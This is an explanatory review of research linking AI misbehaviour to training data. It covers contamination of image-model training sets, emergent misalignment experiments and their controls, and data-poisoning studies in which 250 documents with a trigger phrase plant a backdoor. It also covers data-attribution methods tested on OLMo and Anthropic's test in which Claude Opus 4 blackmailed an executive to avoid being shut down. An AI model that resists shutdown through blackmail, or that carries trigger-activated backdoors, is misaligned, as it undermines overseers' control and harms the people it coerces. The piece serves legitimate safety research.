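The test used 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones. Many of the adversarial prompts came from sites such as Civitai, where people share image models and prompts. The rate of unsafe outputs on the adversarial prompts rose from 18.3% with no contamination to 22.8% at 1.2% contamination and 28.2% at 5%.

Friedrich and colleagues tested too few safe prompts to rule out a small effect of contamination on ordinary users. They conclude that contamination is "invisible to benign users" because the rate of unsafe images on safe prompts stayed around 1%. On 1,000 such prompts, the uncontaminated model produced 12 unsafe images and the 1.2% model produced 9, but the true rate could still have risen by up to about 0.6 percentage points. For a service that makes a million images a day for ordinary users, that would mean up to 6,000 more unsafe images daily. Testing for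 such an effect would require far more safe prompts, but much less compute than training another model.

The researchers used LlavaGuard both to sort the training images and as the main judge of the outputs, so its mistakes could have inflated the effect. They therefore had three other classifiers judge the outputs too. All of them found more unsafe images from the 1.2% model than from the uncontaminated one, but the difference ranged from 1.8 to 4.0 points depending on the classifier.

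### What remains at zero contamination

The residual harm rate is the rate of harmful outputs that remains when a given detector finds no harmful items in the training data. With LlavaGuard as the detector, it was 16.6%. One explanation is that LlavaGuard missed some harmful images. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by keeping only images that four classifiers all labeled safe. This removed 14.7% of the images that LlavaGuard had accepted, and the residual rate fell to 13.6%.

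The 3-point drop is hard to interpret because the five models trained on the original unflagged images differed from one another by more than that. At least two of the other three classifiers flagged 1.0% of the images in the original zero-contamination dataset, which might account for a few points of unsafe output. But no classifier flagged any image in the stricter dataset, and more than one in eight outputs was still unsafe after training on it. Either all four classifiers miss the same harmful material, or the model can make unsafe images without having been trained on any.

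The residual rate also depends on where the images come from. The researchers trained a model on about 1.5 million real photographs from the web that LlavaGuard considered safe, and 23.1% of its outputs were unsafe. Real photographs may well teach a model to depict more of the world, including its unpleasant parts. But the two datasets also differ in their subjects, captions and cropping, so we cannot attribute the extra 6.5 points to realism alone. The researchers measured the effect of contamination only on synthetic images.

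The text encoder made a considerable difference. The residual rate was 9.6% with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to suppress unsafe concepts. The study compares this with 16.6% for the standard encoder, a reduction of 42%, but ordinary CLIP is a closer comparison because it has the same architecture as SafeCLIP. Its rate was 14.7%, and by that measure the safety training lowered the rate by about 35%. Raising contamination from 0% to 1.2% still added 3.8 percentage points with CLIP and 3.4 with SafeCLIP.

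To find out whether the standard encoder carried the residual harm, the researchers identified a direction in its numerical output that separated unsafe prompts from safe ones. Removing that direction did not help, as the rate went from 15.6% to 16.8%. They infer that the image-generating part of the model combines safe elements into unsafe pictures. This inference is reasonable, but they reached it by ruling out alternatives, and they excluded only a single linear direction. The encoder could carry the same information in a more complicated form.

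Further training on safe images then made every model less safe. The researchers fine-tuned the models, or continued training them on a small specialised dataset, using 3,350 attractive images that none of the four classifiers flagged. The uncontaminated model's rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, and the 1.2% model's rose from 20.6% to 26.6%. The study reports that the gap between its cleanest and most contaminated large models narrowed from 9.8 points to 6.9. The gap between the uncontaminated and 1.2% models, which matters to someone deciding whether to filter the original corpus, shrank proportionally much more, from 4.0 points to 1.3.

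The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the models more capable and realistic. That raises the measured rate whatever the fine-tuning images show, so it may explain the increase. Comparing these models with ones fine-tuned on equally safe but less polished images could test this suggestion.

### Checking the headline figures

Friedrich and colleagues describe a "17-fold amplification", which is the 20.6% of outputs that were unsafe divided by the 1.2% of training images that were flagged. But 16.6% of outputs were unsafe even when the training data had no flagged images, so the flagged images account for only 4.0 percentage points. The ratio also depends on the share of adversarial prompts in the test. On the safe prompts, the same model gave 0.9% unsafe outputs, so the same calculation would give a ratio of 0.75, a reduction of a quarter.

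The researchers also state that filtering removes about 35% of the adversarial risk. That figure comes from comparing the uncontaminated model (18.3% on adversarial prompts) with the one at 5% contamination (28.2%). The researchers made the 5% corpus themselves by copying flagged images. Compared with using the original corpus, filtering lowers the rate from 22.8% to 18.3%, a reduction of about 20%. Both percentages are correct for their comparisons, but only the second describes what a developer would gain by filtering the original corpus.

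The title, *No Safe Dose*, also slightly overstates the evidence. The lowest nonzero contamination rate was 0.6%, so the experiment cannot show whether a lower dose would be harmless. On safe prompts, no dose had a measurable effect.

The researchers acknowledge most of the other limits. They tested one family of model architectures at a few dataset sizes and did not test post-training with rewards. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which develops FLUX and provided computing resources. As an image-model developer, the company has a commercial interest in how much responsibility people assign to training data. The team has made its models, outputs and safety labels available to approved researchers, who can have the images judged again.

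### What control data can rule out

Flagged images differ from unflagged ones in many ways besides being unsafe. They may contain more people, more skin or darker scenes. Comparing models trained with and without them shows the combined effect of all these differences. To find out which feature matters, researchers need control data that share some features of the flagged images and lack others.

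A good example is the set of experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a language model shows broadly harmful behaviour after training on a narrow kind of bad data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on programming requests answered with insecure code. The users in these examples had not asked for security flaws, and the assistant never mentioned them. On questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice.

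This before-and-after comparison alone leaves several explanations open. Any fine-tuning, or any training on code, might weaken a model's good conduct. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that the original team used to test these possibilities. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made the models trained on it broadly misaligned.

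The secure-code control makes it unlikely that fine-tuning or programming alone was responsible. The teaching control narrows the explanation further, because its answers are identical to those in the harmful dataset. If insecure code were enough, both datasets should have had the same effect. The datasets differ in how the answer relates to the request, since the assistant helps a teacher in the control but inserts an undisclosed flaw into a user's program in the harmful dataset.

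The teaching result depended on the test prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on the teaching data and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they presented the same questions as material for a class, with a note that the purpose was legitimate, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either version. The team trained seven models on each dataset, so a single odd run is unlikely to explain the difference. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. When a control produces no harm, that result therefore applies only to the model and prompts the researchers tested.

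Another control changes the format of the training data but keeps the content the same. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice. Misalignment fell in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average. They also found that fine-tuned models behaved worse on prompts that the original model represented as similar to the training examples. Part of the apparent effect of harmful content may therefore come from how closely its format matches the test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark study, describes the cause of the broad effect as still contested, with explanations based on a harmful persona, the intent that the data imply, and the training process itself.

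The secure-code control also provides a better baseline for measuring the effect. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety somewhat, so Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, define emergent misalignment as the difference between a model trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. They then trained 12 openly available models, twice each, and found a significant difference in both runs for only two, which had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. Three more showed it only in the second run, so a study with a single run could have reported either two or five susceptible models.

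Their results also show that the amount of harm measured from the same data can depend on the prompts and on when training stops. On eight questions that Betley's team highlighted for their interesting answers, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's responses were misaligned. On the team's 48 preregistered questions, the figure was 6%. In one run of the largest model, misalignment had not yet appeared after 8 of 40 training steps, although the model had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding task.

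Automated judges are a weak point in this work too. Schreiber and Goldstein compared two of them on 100 answers and found moderate agreement, 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Li, Dai and colleagues compared their judge with human scores on 200 answers and found a correlation of 0.60. Errors of this size matter less when they affect both groups equally, which is another advantage of a well-matched control.

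### Why dose depends on the mechanism

Real training data usually contains a few bad examples among many good ones. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions and trained at least three GPT-4o models on each mixture. On the standard questions, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the prompt also told the model to write its answer as Python code, the rate was 22.3% at 20% insecure code and 25.0% at 90%. The dose–response curve was nearly flat in both cases, but the rates were much higher with the added instruction.

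Misalignment appeared under the coding instruction even when only 5% of the mixture was insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a pattern of activity inside the model, which the study associates with a toxic persona, strengthens when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data is incorrect.

Far smaller proportions are enough to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus, each with a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. A successful attack makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write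 normally otherwise. The team trained 72 models, three for each combination of conditions.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, about 22 times less. The number of poisoned documents predicted success better than their proportion, which did not predict it. The same held for a backdoor that switches the model from English to German. It also held when the researchers fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

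This seems to contradict the image experiment, where the same 96,000 flagged images had a larger effect in a smaller corpus. The likely explanation lies in what the clean data teach the model about the situation in which the harm appears. Suppose that a certain kind of prompt matches h harmful and s harmless examples in the training data. A model that reproduces the patterns of its data will respond to such prompts with harmful output at a rate of roughly

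h / (h + s),

provided it has seen enough examples to learn the pattern at all.

For ordinary subjects, adding clean data lowers the share of examples that are harmful. If 100 of 10,000 beach photographs in a corpus show nudity, the share is 1%, and adding another 10,000 beach photographs without nudity halves it, even though the number of harmful images stays the same. But all 250 documents that contain the trigger phrase continue with gibberish, so the share is 100% however many documents without the phrase are added. The only other requirement is enough examples for the model to learn from, which in these experiments meant somewhere between 100 and 250.

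The same reasoning could explain the results from mixing insecure code with conversation. A standard question resembles the helpful conversations, which train the model to give a good answer. An instruction to write Python resembles the insecure examples and has few harmless counterparts in the mixture. None of these studies tested the explanation directly. A simple test would be to add clean documents in which the trigger phrase precedes normal text. If the explanation is right, an attacker would then need more poisoned documents, and the attack's success would start to depend on the proportion of poisoned documents among those containing the phrase.

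In their poisoning experiments, Souly and colleagues studied only simple backdoors, and more complicated behaviours may need more examples. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the team did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training. Their figure of 250 poisoned documents does not show that 250 hateful web pages would make a chatbot hateful, because a normal corpus contains much other text on the same subjects. A developer also cannot rule out a backdoor by reporting that harmful documents make up only a thousandth of a percent of the corpus.

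## Tracing a behaviour back to training examples

A retraining experiment can only test data that researchers have already identified. If a model misbehaves and nobody knows why, the responsible examples may be a few thousand among hundreds of thousands, and retraining without each one in turn would take far too long. Training data attribution narrows the search by scoring every training example by its estimated contribution to the behaviour. But different methods often rank the same examples very differently, and a high score is only a prediction about what would happen without the example. To test the prediction, researchers have to change the top-ranked examples and retrain.

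### The influence function

The best-known score estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, write it as

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The training example is z, and θ is the list of all the model's parameters. The behaviour is f(θ), a single number such as the average log-probability the model assigns to a set of harmful answers. L(z, θ) is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the example. The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each parameter increases. H is the Hessian, a table of how the gradient of the whole training loss changes with each parameter, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T means the last step multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the products.

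The calculation runs from right to left. Extra weight on z pushes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on z, hence the minus sign. The rest of the training data limits this movement more in some directions than in others. The inverse Hessian accounts for this and gives the parameter change after training settles again. The gradient of f then converts the parameter change into a change in behaviour. A positive score predicts that more weight on the example would strengthen the behaviour and less weight would weaken it.

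Suppose a model with one parameter is trained to predict a single number from the training values 1, 2, 3 and 10, with half the squared error as its loss. It learns to predict their average, 4. If f is the prediction itself, the Hessian is 1 and the influence of the value 10 is 10 − 4 = 6. Each example has a quarter of the weight, so removing the 10 should change the prediction by −6/4, from 4 to 2.5. Retraining on the other three values gives 2.

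The estimate is inaccurate because the formula uses the slope at the original solution, and removing a quarter of the data is too large a change for that slope to remain a good guide. In this model, removing a share s of the data always changes the prediction by 1/(1 − s) times the estimate. The error is negligible when removing one example in a million but not when removing a tenth of the dataset. Large neural networks have no such simple correction.

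### Approximations and substitutes

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries. A common approximation, EK-FAC, handles each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of the Hessian with a combination of much smaller matrices. Researchers can reduce the computation further by fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, so they need gradients only for the added parameters.

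Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian. It compares the direction in which an example pushes the parameters with the direction that would strengthen the behaviour. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Some versions add up comparisons from several points in training. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared EK-FAC with gradient similarity on harmful advice and found EK-FAC only slightly better.

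Activation probes use activations, the internal values a model computes as it processes text. Researchers collect activations for answers that show the behaviour and answers that do not, then find a direction that separates the two groups. They score each training example by how closely its activations match that direction. This takes much less compute than calculating gradients, but it measures an example's resemblance to the behaviour without modelling what happens during training.

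The simplest method is to give a language model a description of the behaviour and have it read and score every training example. This method needs no access to the internals of the model under investigation, but it can only find examples whose connection with the behaviour is recognisable from the text.

### Comparing with random removal

To turn a ranking into causal evidence, researchers remove the k highest-scoring examples, retrain from the same starting point with the same settings, and measure the behaviour again. Removing any k examples may weaken a behaviour, because the model gets less training and because even a random sample contains its share of the responsible examples. Researchers therefore also retrain without k randomly chosen examples. The ranking's own contribution is

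rate after random removal − rate after targeted removal.

Suppose the rate of harmful answers is 20% in the original model, 14% after removing random training examples, and 12% after removing the highest-ranked ones. The ranking then accounts for only 2 points of the 8-point drop, since random removal alone lowers the rate by 6.

Researchers can also alter the top-ranked examples instead of removing them, for instance by reversing their labels. They then need to train the comparison model on data with the same alteration made to an equal number of random examples.

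Removing random examples controls for the number removed but not for their type. If the top-ranked examples are mostly requests for fiction, removing a random sample of fiction requests would be a stricter comparison.

### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

OLMo 2 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data and intermediate versions. Post-training started with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then used pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that the second step made the 7-billion-parameter model sometimes comply with a harmful request if the user added an innocuous formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

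The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 120 such prompts from real users. A language model classified 7.63% of the answers as harmful. The rate was close to zero before the preference training, and it remained low afterwards when the formatting instruction was absent.

The preference data contained 378,341 pairs, and nobody had deliberately planted harmful examples among them. For each prompt, several of 20 language models supplied answers, and GPT-4o graded them. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and a random choice from the others became the rejected one.

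To build their probe, Xiao and Aranguri found 150 prompts that triggered the habit and averaged the difference in activations between harmful and harmless answers. They then computed the difference between the two answers in each training pair and ranked the pairs by its cosine similarity to the probe. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a summary from Goodfire, the AI research company where Aranguri works, describes the highest-scoring pairs. In one, a user asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the preferred answer supplies it while the rejected answer declines. In the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred answer is the refusal.

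Xiao and Aranguri then removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and repeated the preference training. They did the same with rankings from a gradient method and from a language model that scored each answer's toxicity. The resulting rates of harmful answers were as follows.

| Pairs changed | Random | Gradient similarity | Probe | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
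| 3,000 removed | 6.78% | 3.75% | 5.13% | 3.48% |
| 12,000 removed | 8.18% | 3.10% | 3.30% | 3.90% |
| 30,000 removed | 6.67% | 5.78% | 2.86% | 3.61% |
| 3,000 switched | 7.68% | 6.71% | 6.38% | 6.89% |
| 12,000 switched | 5.16% | 2.57% | 6.33% | 4.63% |
| 30,000 switched | 4.96% | 2.51% | 1.66% | 3.73% |

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the dataset, lowered the rate by 63% from the original 7.63%, and by 57% compared with random removal. Switching the labels in the same pairs lowered the rate by 78% from the original, and by about two thirds compared with random switching. Switching 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate by 35% from the original, perhaps because so many reversed labels weaken the preference training as a whole.

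Switching also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%, whether the researchers chose the pairs with the probe or at random. Removal did not lower the score.

This is good evidence that the top-ranked pairs contributed to the habit, but weaker evidence that the probe works better than the other methods. The judge achieved most of its reduction with only 3,000 pairs, and the gradient method did slightly better than the probe at 12,000. The published margins of error, about half a point or less, reflect variation among prompts but not among training runs. The three random removals gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, so a difference of a point or so between two retrained models may be due to chance.

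Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the toxicity judge. The $30 does not include building the probe, which required 150 prompts. To find them, the researchers generated 8,000 candidates and sampled 100 answers to each, with and without a formatting instruction, from the model before and after preference training. Another model then had to judge all 3.2 million answers. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, but the toxicity judge needed none.

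Attribution also worked for larger groups of data. Some of the 20 source models had written a disproportionate share of the preferred answers in the top-ranked pairs. Removing all pairs from the four most over-represented models lowered the harmful rate to 2.33% using the probe's ranking, and to 1.17% using a variant that compared each pair with the 150 prompts separately. A developer could therefore audit a few data sources instead of thousands of individual pairs.

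### Planted and ordinary behaviours in OLMo 3

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee applied similar methods to OLMo 3, the next generation of the same model family, and usually failed to remove the target behaviour. They first checked the methods on a dataset where the cause of the misbehaviour was known, a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on this mixture produced emergent misalignment. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

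| Basis for removing 6,000 examples | Share of bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during training | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Model judge | 97.3% | 0% |
| Known labels | 100% | 0% |

Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the influence function's advantage of 1.8 points over random removal is within sampling error. The probe and the judge clearly worked, though the judge's test was easy because the bad examples were all about finance and the others were general conversation. The influence function removed more of the bad examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, so counting the bad examples a method finds is a poor substitute for retraining.

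Rosser and Lee then studied seven behaviours that appeared more often after OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning. These included bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question, leaning liberal on politics, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they removed the top-ranked 10% or 25% of about 25,000 training examples. Whichever method they used, targeted removal generally did no better than random removal, with refusal the main exception.

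Only about 0.2% of the training examples, some 50 in total, contained anything like the phrase about valid feelings. Removing 2,500 top-ranked examples did not make the model use the phrase less. In another experiment, the researchers deleted every bold marker from the training data, but the retrained model still used bold type in as many answers as before.

Removing the training examples that the probe ranked highest for references to ethical frameworks greatly reduced that behaviour, but this result was misleading because the model had barely learned to act as an assistant. Its other behaviours also all resembled those of the model before fine-tuning. The researchers noticed the problem only because they measured those behaviours too.

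They offer two explanations for the failures. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviours through small contributions from nearly all the data, so that no small group of examples is responsible. Or the model may already have learned them in midtraining, as part of an assistant persona that almost any fine-tuning on assistant answers brings out.

Several results support the second explanation. Fine-tuning only on coding problems, or only on reasoning problems, produced most of the same behaviours. OLMo 3's midtraining data already included a collection of assistant conversations that the developers later reused for fine-tuning. When the researchers began the midtrained model's answer with "Okay," its behaviour moved towards that of the fine-tuned model. When they started from a version without midtraining, removal worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. These results don't rule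 out the first explanation, and the researchers say that confirming their account would take further work.

Refusal fits the same account. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone did not increase it, but refusal returned when the researchers added the top-ranked quarter of refusal examples to the coding data. This supports the removal result, in which taking out the same kind of data weakened the behaviour.

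The experiment was much smaller than OLMo 3's real post-training. The researchers used a 1% sample of the fine-tuning data and trained only LoRA parameters. Their model gave a usable assistant answer 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published version. They tested each model on 100 questions per behaviour, so if half the answers show a behaviour, a difference of less than about 14 points between two models could be chance. They also instructed the judge to ignore the topic of each example and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging. This may have hurt its ranking, since it seems a poor way to find the examples that lead a model to use bold type.

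The OLMo 2 habit was easier to trace partly because it was almost absent before preference training, so the responsible data had to be in that stage or interact with it. The preference data also contained pairs that directly rewarded the habit. A ranking of fine-tuning examples cannot identify the source of a behaviour the model learned in midtraining, however accurate the scores are.

### When every example is harmful

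Paulo and colleagues studied a dataset in which all 5,900 examples gave bad career advice. A model trained on it gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The researchers trained 12 models for each kind of removal, using four initialisations and three data orderings, which makes these modest differences more credible.

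Some bad advice therefore did more damage than other bad advice. A classifier of harmful text was much worse at identifying these differences. Removing the examples it scored as most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong, but these traits explained only part of the ranking, and the researchers did not find a convincing reason for the rest.

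Even the least influential examples were harmful. Training on a random 5% of the dataset produced roughly as much misalignment as training on all of it, which explains why removing 20% had so little effect.

### Why methods disagree

Some disagreements arise from the different kinds of influence that Li and colleagues distinguish. The following comparison adds probes and judges to their list of common scores.

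| Method | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|
| Influence function | What if the example had slightly more weight and training settled again? |
| Gradient similarity | What if the model took one more training step on the example? |
| Activation probe | Does the example resemble the behaviour inside the model? |
| Model judge | Does the example look, to a reader, as if it would teach the behaviour? |
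| Removal and retraining | What if the example had never been in the data? |

How investigators measure the behaviour also affects which training examples they find. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on school science questions after corrupting some of the answers and some of the explanations. Scores based on how strongly the model favoured an answer were good at finding the corrupted answers, but scores based on the wording of the explanation were not. The wording-based scores worked better for finding corrupted explanations. An investigator who used only one of these measures could miss one type of corrupted data.

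In a second test, the researchers planted a backdoor that made the model answer wrongly when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. They ranked the training examples with a method that adds up gradient comparisons during training. When they measured the behaviour by the model's preference for the wrong answer, 95% of the examples ranked in the top 5% were poisoned, compared with 57% when they used the average loss over the whole response. Removing the top 10% of the preference-based ranking cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on ordinary questions.

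Attribution methods also draw on different information. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text representations from separate models, or overlap in wording. The researchers tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that used the same kind of information. When the kinds differed, accuracy exceeded 65% only between word-overlap and text-representation methods.

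Individual examples help to explain the gap. Word-overlap methods often matched examples that shared a prompt template but had little else in common. Methods based on gradients or internal states grouped safety refusals with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, apparently because both explain a limitation instead of solving a task. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Naming the method before looking at any ranking would make this harder, as would reporting the results of every method tried.

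Other disagreements are plain errors. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained models on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. When one document stated a fact, TRAK, a gradient-based method, found it about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated the fact in different words, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. The success rate of EK-FAC, another attribution method, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the format of the test question reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero.

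Yu and colleagues attribute much of this failure to two features of the calculation. First, the usual loss gives a word a gradient proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to it. Once the model has learned a fact and predicts the key word with 99% confidence, this factor shrinks that word's gradient to a hundredth. Second, averaging over a whole document dilutes the few relevant words with many irrelevant ones.

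The researchers switched to a loss without the 1 − p factor and kept only each document's ten highest-scoring words. In one test, this raised the success rate of a simple gradient method from 1% to 100%. Keyword search had already done well because the invented names were unique. It would be much less useful for a behaviour such as flattery, which has no distinctive vocabulary.

Influence rankings also differ between models. Paulo and colleagues compared influence scores for the same examples across three model families. For car advice, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and educational advice some were negative. Different training runs of a single model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Removing the examples that scored highest for another model usually changed OLMo 3's behaviour less than removing those that scored highest for OLMo 3 itself. Investigators may therefore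 identify the wrong examples if they cannot examine a company's model and trace the behaviour in an open one instead.

### What a failed removal shows

If removing the top-ranked examples changes the behaviour no more than removing random ones, the behaviour does not depend especially on those examples, given the rest of the training data. This is enough to reject a claim that deleting them would fix the model. The examples may still have influenced the behaviour, because other examples could be enough to produce it without them. Training data could also still be the cause, since the ranking may have missed the responsible examples or the model may have learned the behaviour in an earlier training stage.

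Luo and colleagues tested whether training examples can be used to change a model's behaviour even when removing them has no clear effect. They studied whether four models declined to answer unanswerable questions, and used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction. Rewriting their answers to either decline or answer the question changed the behaviour in the intended direction, usually by much more than rewriting random examples did.

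Refusals in OLMo 2 7B showed a similar pattern. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model's safety score was 0.84 out of 1. Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal lowered it to 0.83, while deleting random examples lowered it to 0.81. Rewriting the selected examples to comply with requests lowered the score to 0.42, compared with 0.63 after rewriting random examples.

The influence scores had therefore identified examples where new answers would have an unusually large effect. But rewriting the answers adds new training material, so it shows what the model can learn from those prompts, not that the original answers caused its behaviour. That may be enough for a developer who wants to repair the model, but blaming the original data requires evidence that it caused the behaviour.

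Further experiments can help explain a failed removal. Testing the model from before the stage in question shows whether the behaviour was already there, although it may not be visible in a model that cannot yet hold a conversation. Training on an unrelated slice of the data shows whether the behaviour depends on particular content. Planting known bad examples in the same dataset tests whether the ranking method can find them. The planted examples should be about as rare and as hard to recognise as the suspected ones, because success on a mixture that is half financial advice is weak evidence that the method can find 50 examples among 25,000.

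## Deciding whether a link is established or only proposed

Audits, retraining experiments and attribution scores each help answer part of a causal question, so judging a whole claim means combining their results. A link between data and behaviour is established if changing only the data in question changed the behaviour, the result held up when researchers repeated the experiment, and the result covers the kind of model the claim is about. The link is only proposed, though it may well be real, if the claim fits the observations but a rival explanation fits them too.

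The grade applies to a claim as worded. A writer might cite the same experiments for "Training on insecure code can make GPT-4o broadly misaligned" and "bad data makes chatbots evil", but they support only the first, narrower claim.

### Six questions

The following questions are working criteria and do not come from an official standard. They are easiest to use in this order.

1. Was the material in the model's training data?
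2. Did changing only that material change the behaviour?
3. Did the effect appear on tests unrelated to the material?
4. Have researchers excluded the rival explanations?
5. Has anyone repeated the result?
6. Does the result carry over to the model and training stage in the claim?

If the material was never in the training data, the claim that it caused the harm is false and no experiment is needed. For example, a model cannot have learned from text that appeared after its developers collected the corpus.

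Changing only the training data is important because developers often improve the data and the post-training together. If the new model behaves better, they can tell that the combined changes helped, but not which one was responsible.

Tests unrelated to the training documents matter because a model trained on descriptions of a situation also learns what happens in that situation. Suppose a developer trains a model on a thousand stories in which an AI lies to an auditor, and the model then lies to auditors. It has learned the plot of the stories, but to show that it has become dishonest in general, the developer would have to test whether it also lies to people the stories leave out, such as customers or examiners.

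Researchers can rule out a rival explanation if it predicts a result that they look for and do not find. For example, the secure-code control ruled out the idea that training on any programming data would make a model misbehave. A replication should use new training runs. It provides stronger evidence if another team does it with its own prompts and judges, because this can also expose mistakes in the original set-up.

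A link is only proposed if nobody has changed the data while keeping everything else the same, if a serious rival explanation remains, or if all the evidence comes from a single run. If the effect appears only on related tests, or only in small models, the link can still be established as long as the claim is limited to those tests or models.

### Anthropic's claim about blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic tested how its model Claude Opus 4 would react to the threat of being shut down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* describes the set-up. Researchers gave the model control of a fictional company's email system and told it to consider what its actions would mean for its long-term goals. The emails implied that an executive was about to take the model offline and was having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail up to 96% of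 the time. Anthropic calls such behaviour agentic misalignment, meaning harmful action by a model carrying out a task on its own with tools such as email.

On 8 May 2026 Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". It added that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Some coverage dropped the word "believed" and presented the claim as a finding. Thubron (2026) is headlined *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*, and The Indian Express wrote that the company had traced the behaviour to its training data.

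Anthropic published two accounts of the research on the same day. The shorter one, *Teaching Claude why*, concludes that the behaviour came mainly from the pretrained model and that post-training failed to discourage it enough. The technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), adds that the model "most likely" picked up its expectations about AI from science fiction. The post on X is more specific than either, since it names one kind of text as the original source. Pretraining data also contains crime novels, news reports of extortion and accounts of office politics, so evidence that blackmail came from pretraining does not show that it came from text about AI.

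Stories about hostile AI were almost certainly in Claude's training data, since they are common on the web, although Anthropic gives no figure for how much of the corpus they make up. The remaining questions are harder to answer.

### What Anthropic tested

Kutasov and colleagues began with three possible explanations for Claude's blackmail. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded it. Training in other skills might have generalised badly. Or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model behaved as it had learned to in pretraining. They favour the last explanation because most safety training at the time of Claude 4 consisted of chat conversations without tool use.

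To test whether post-training was accidentally rewarding misaligned behaviour, Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of it, focused on alignment data, on a smaller, Haiku-class model. The rate of misaligned actions fell slightly and levelled off early. If this training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen. This is evidence against accidental rewards in the alignment data, at least for a small model.

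The evidence about training in other skills is much weaker. In a further experiment, Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred behaviour, to four versions of a Haiku-class model. The versions that started out better behaved stayed better behaved than the others, and behaviour improved even in the baseline. The researchers take this as a sign that neither kind of post-training was the source of the bad behaviour. But they used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the experiment could not show what rewards for coding or other skills would have done.

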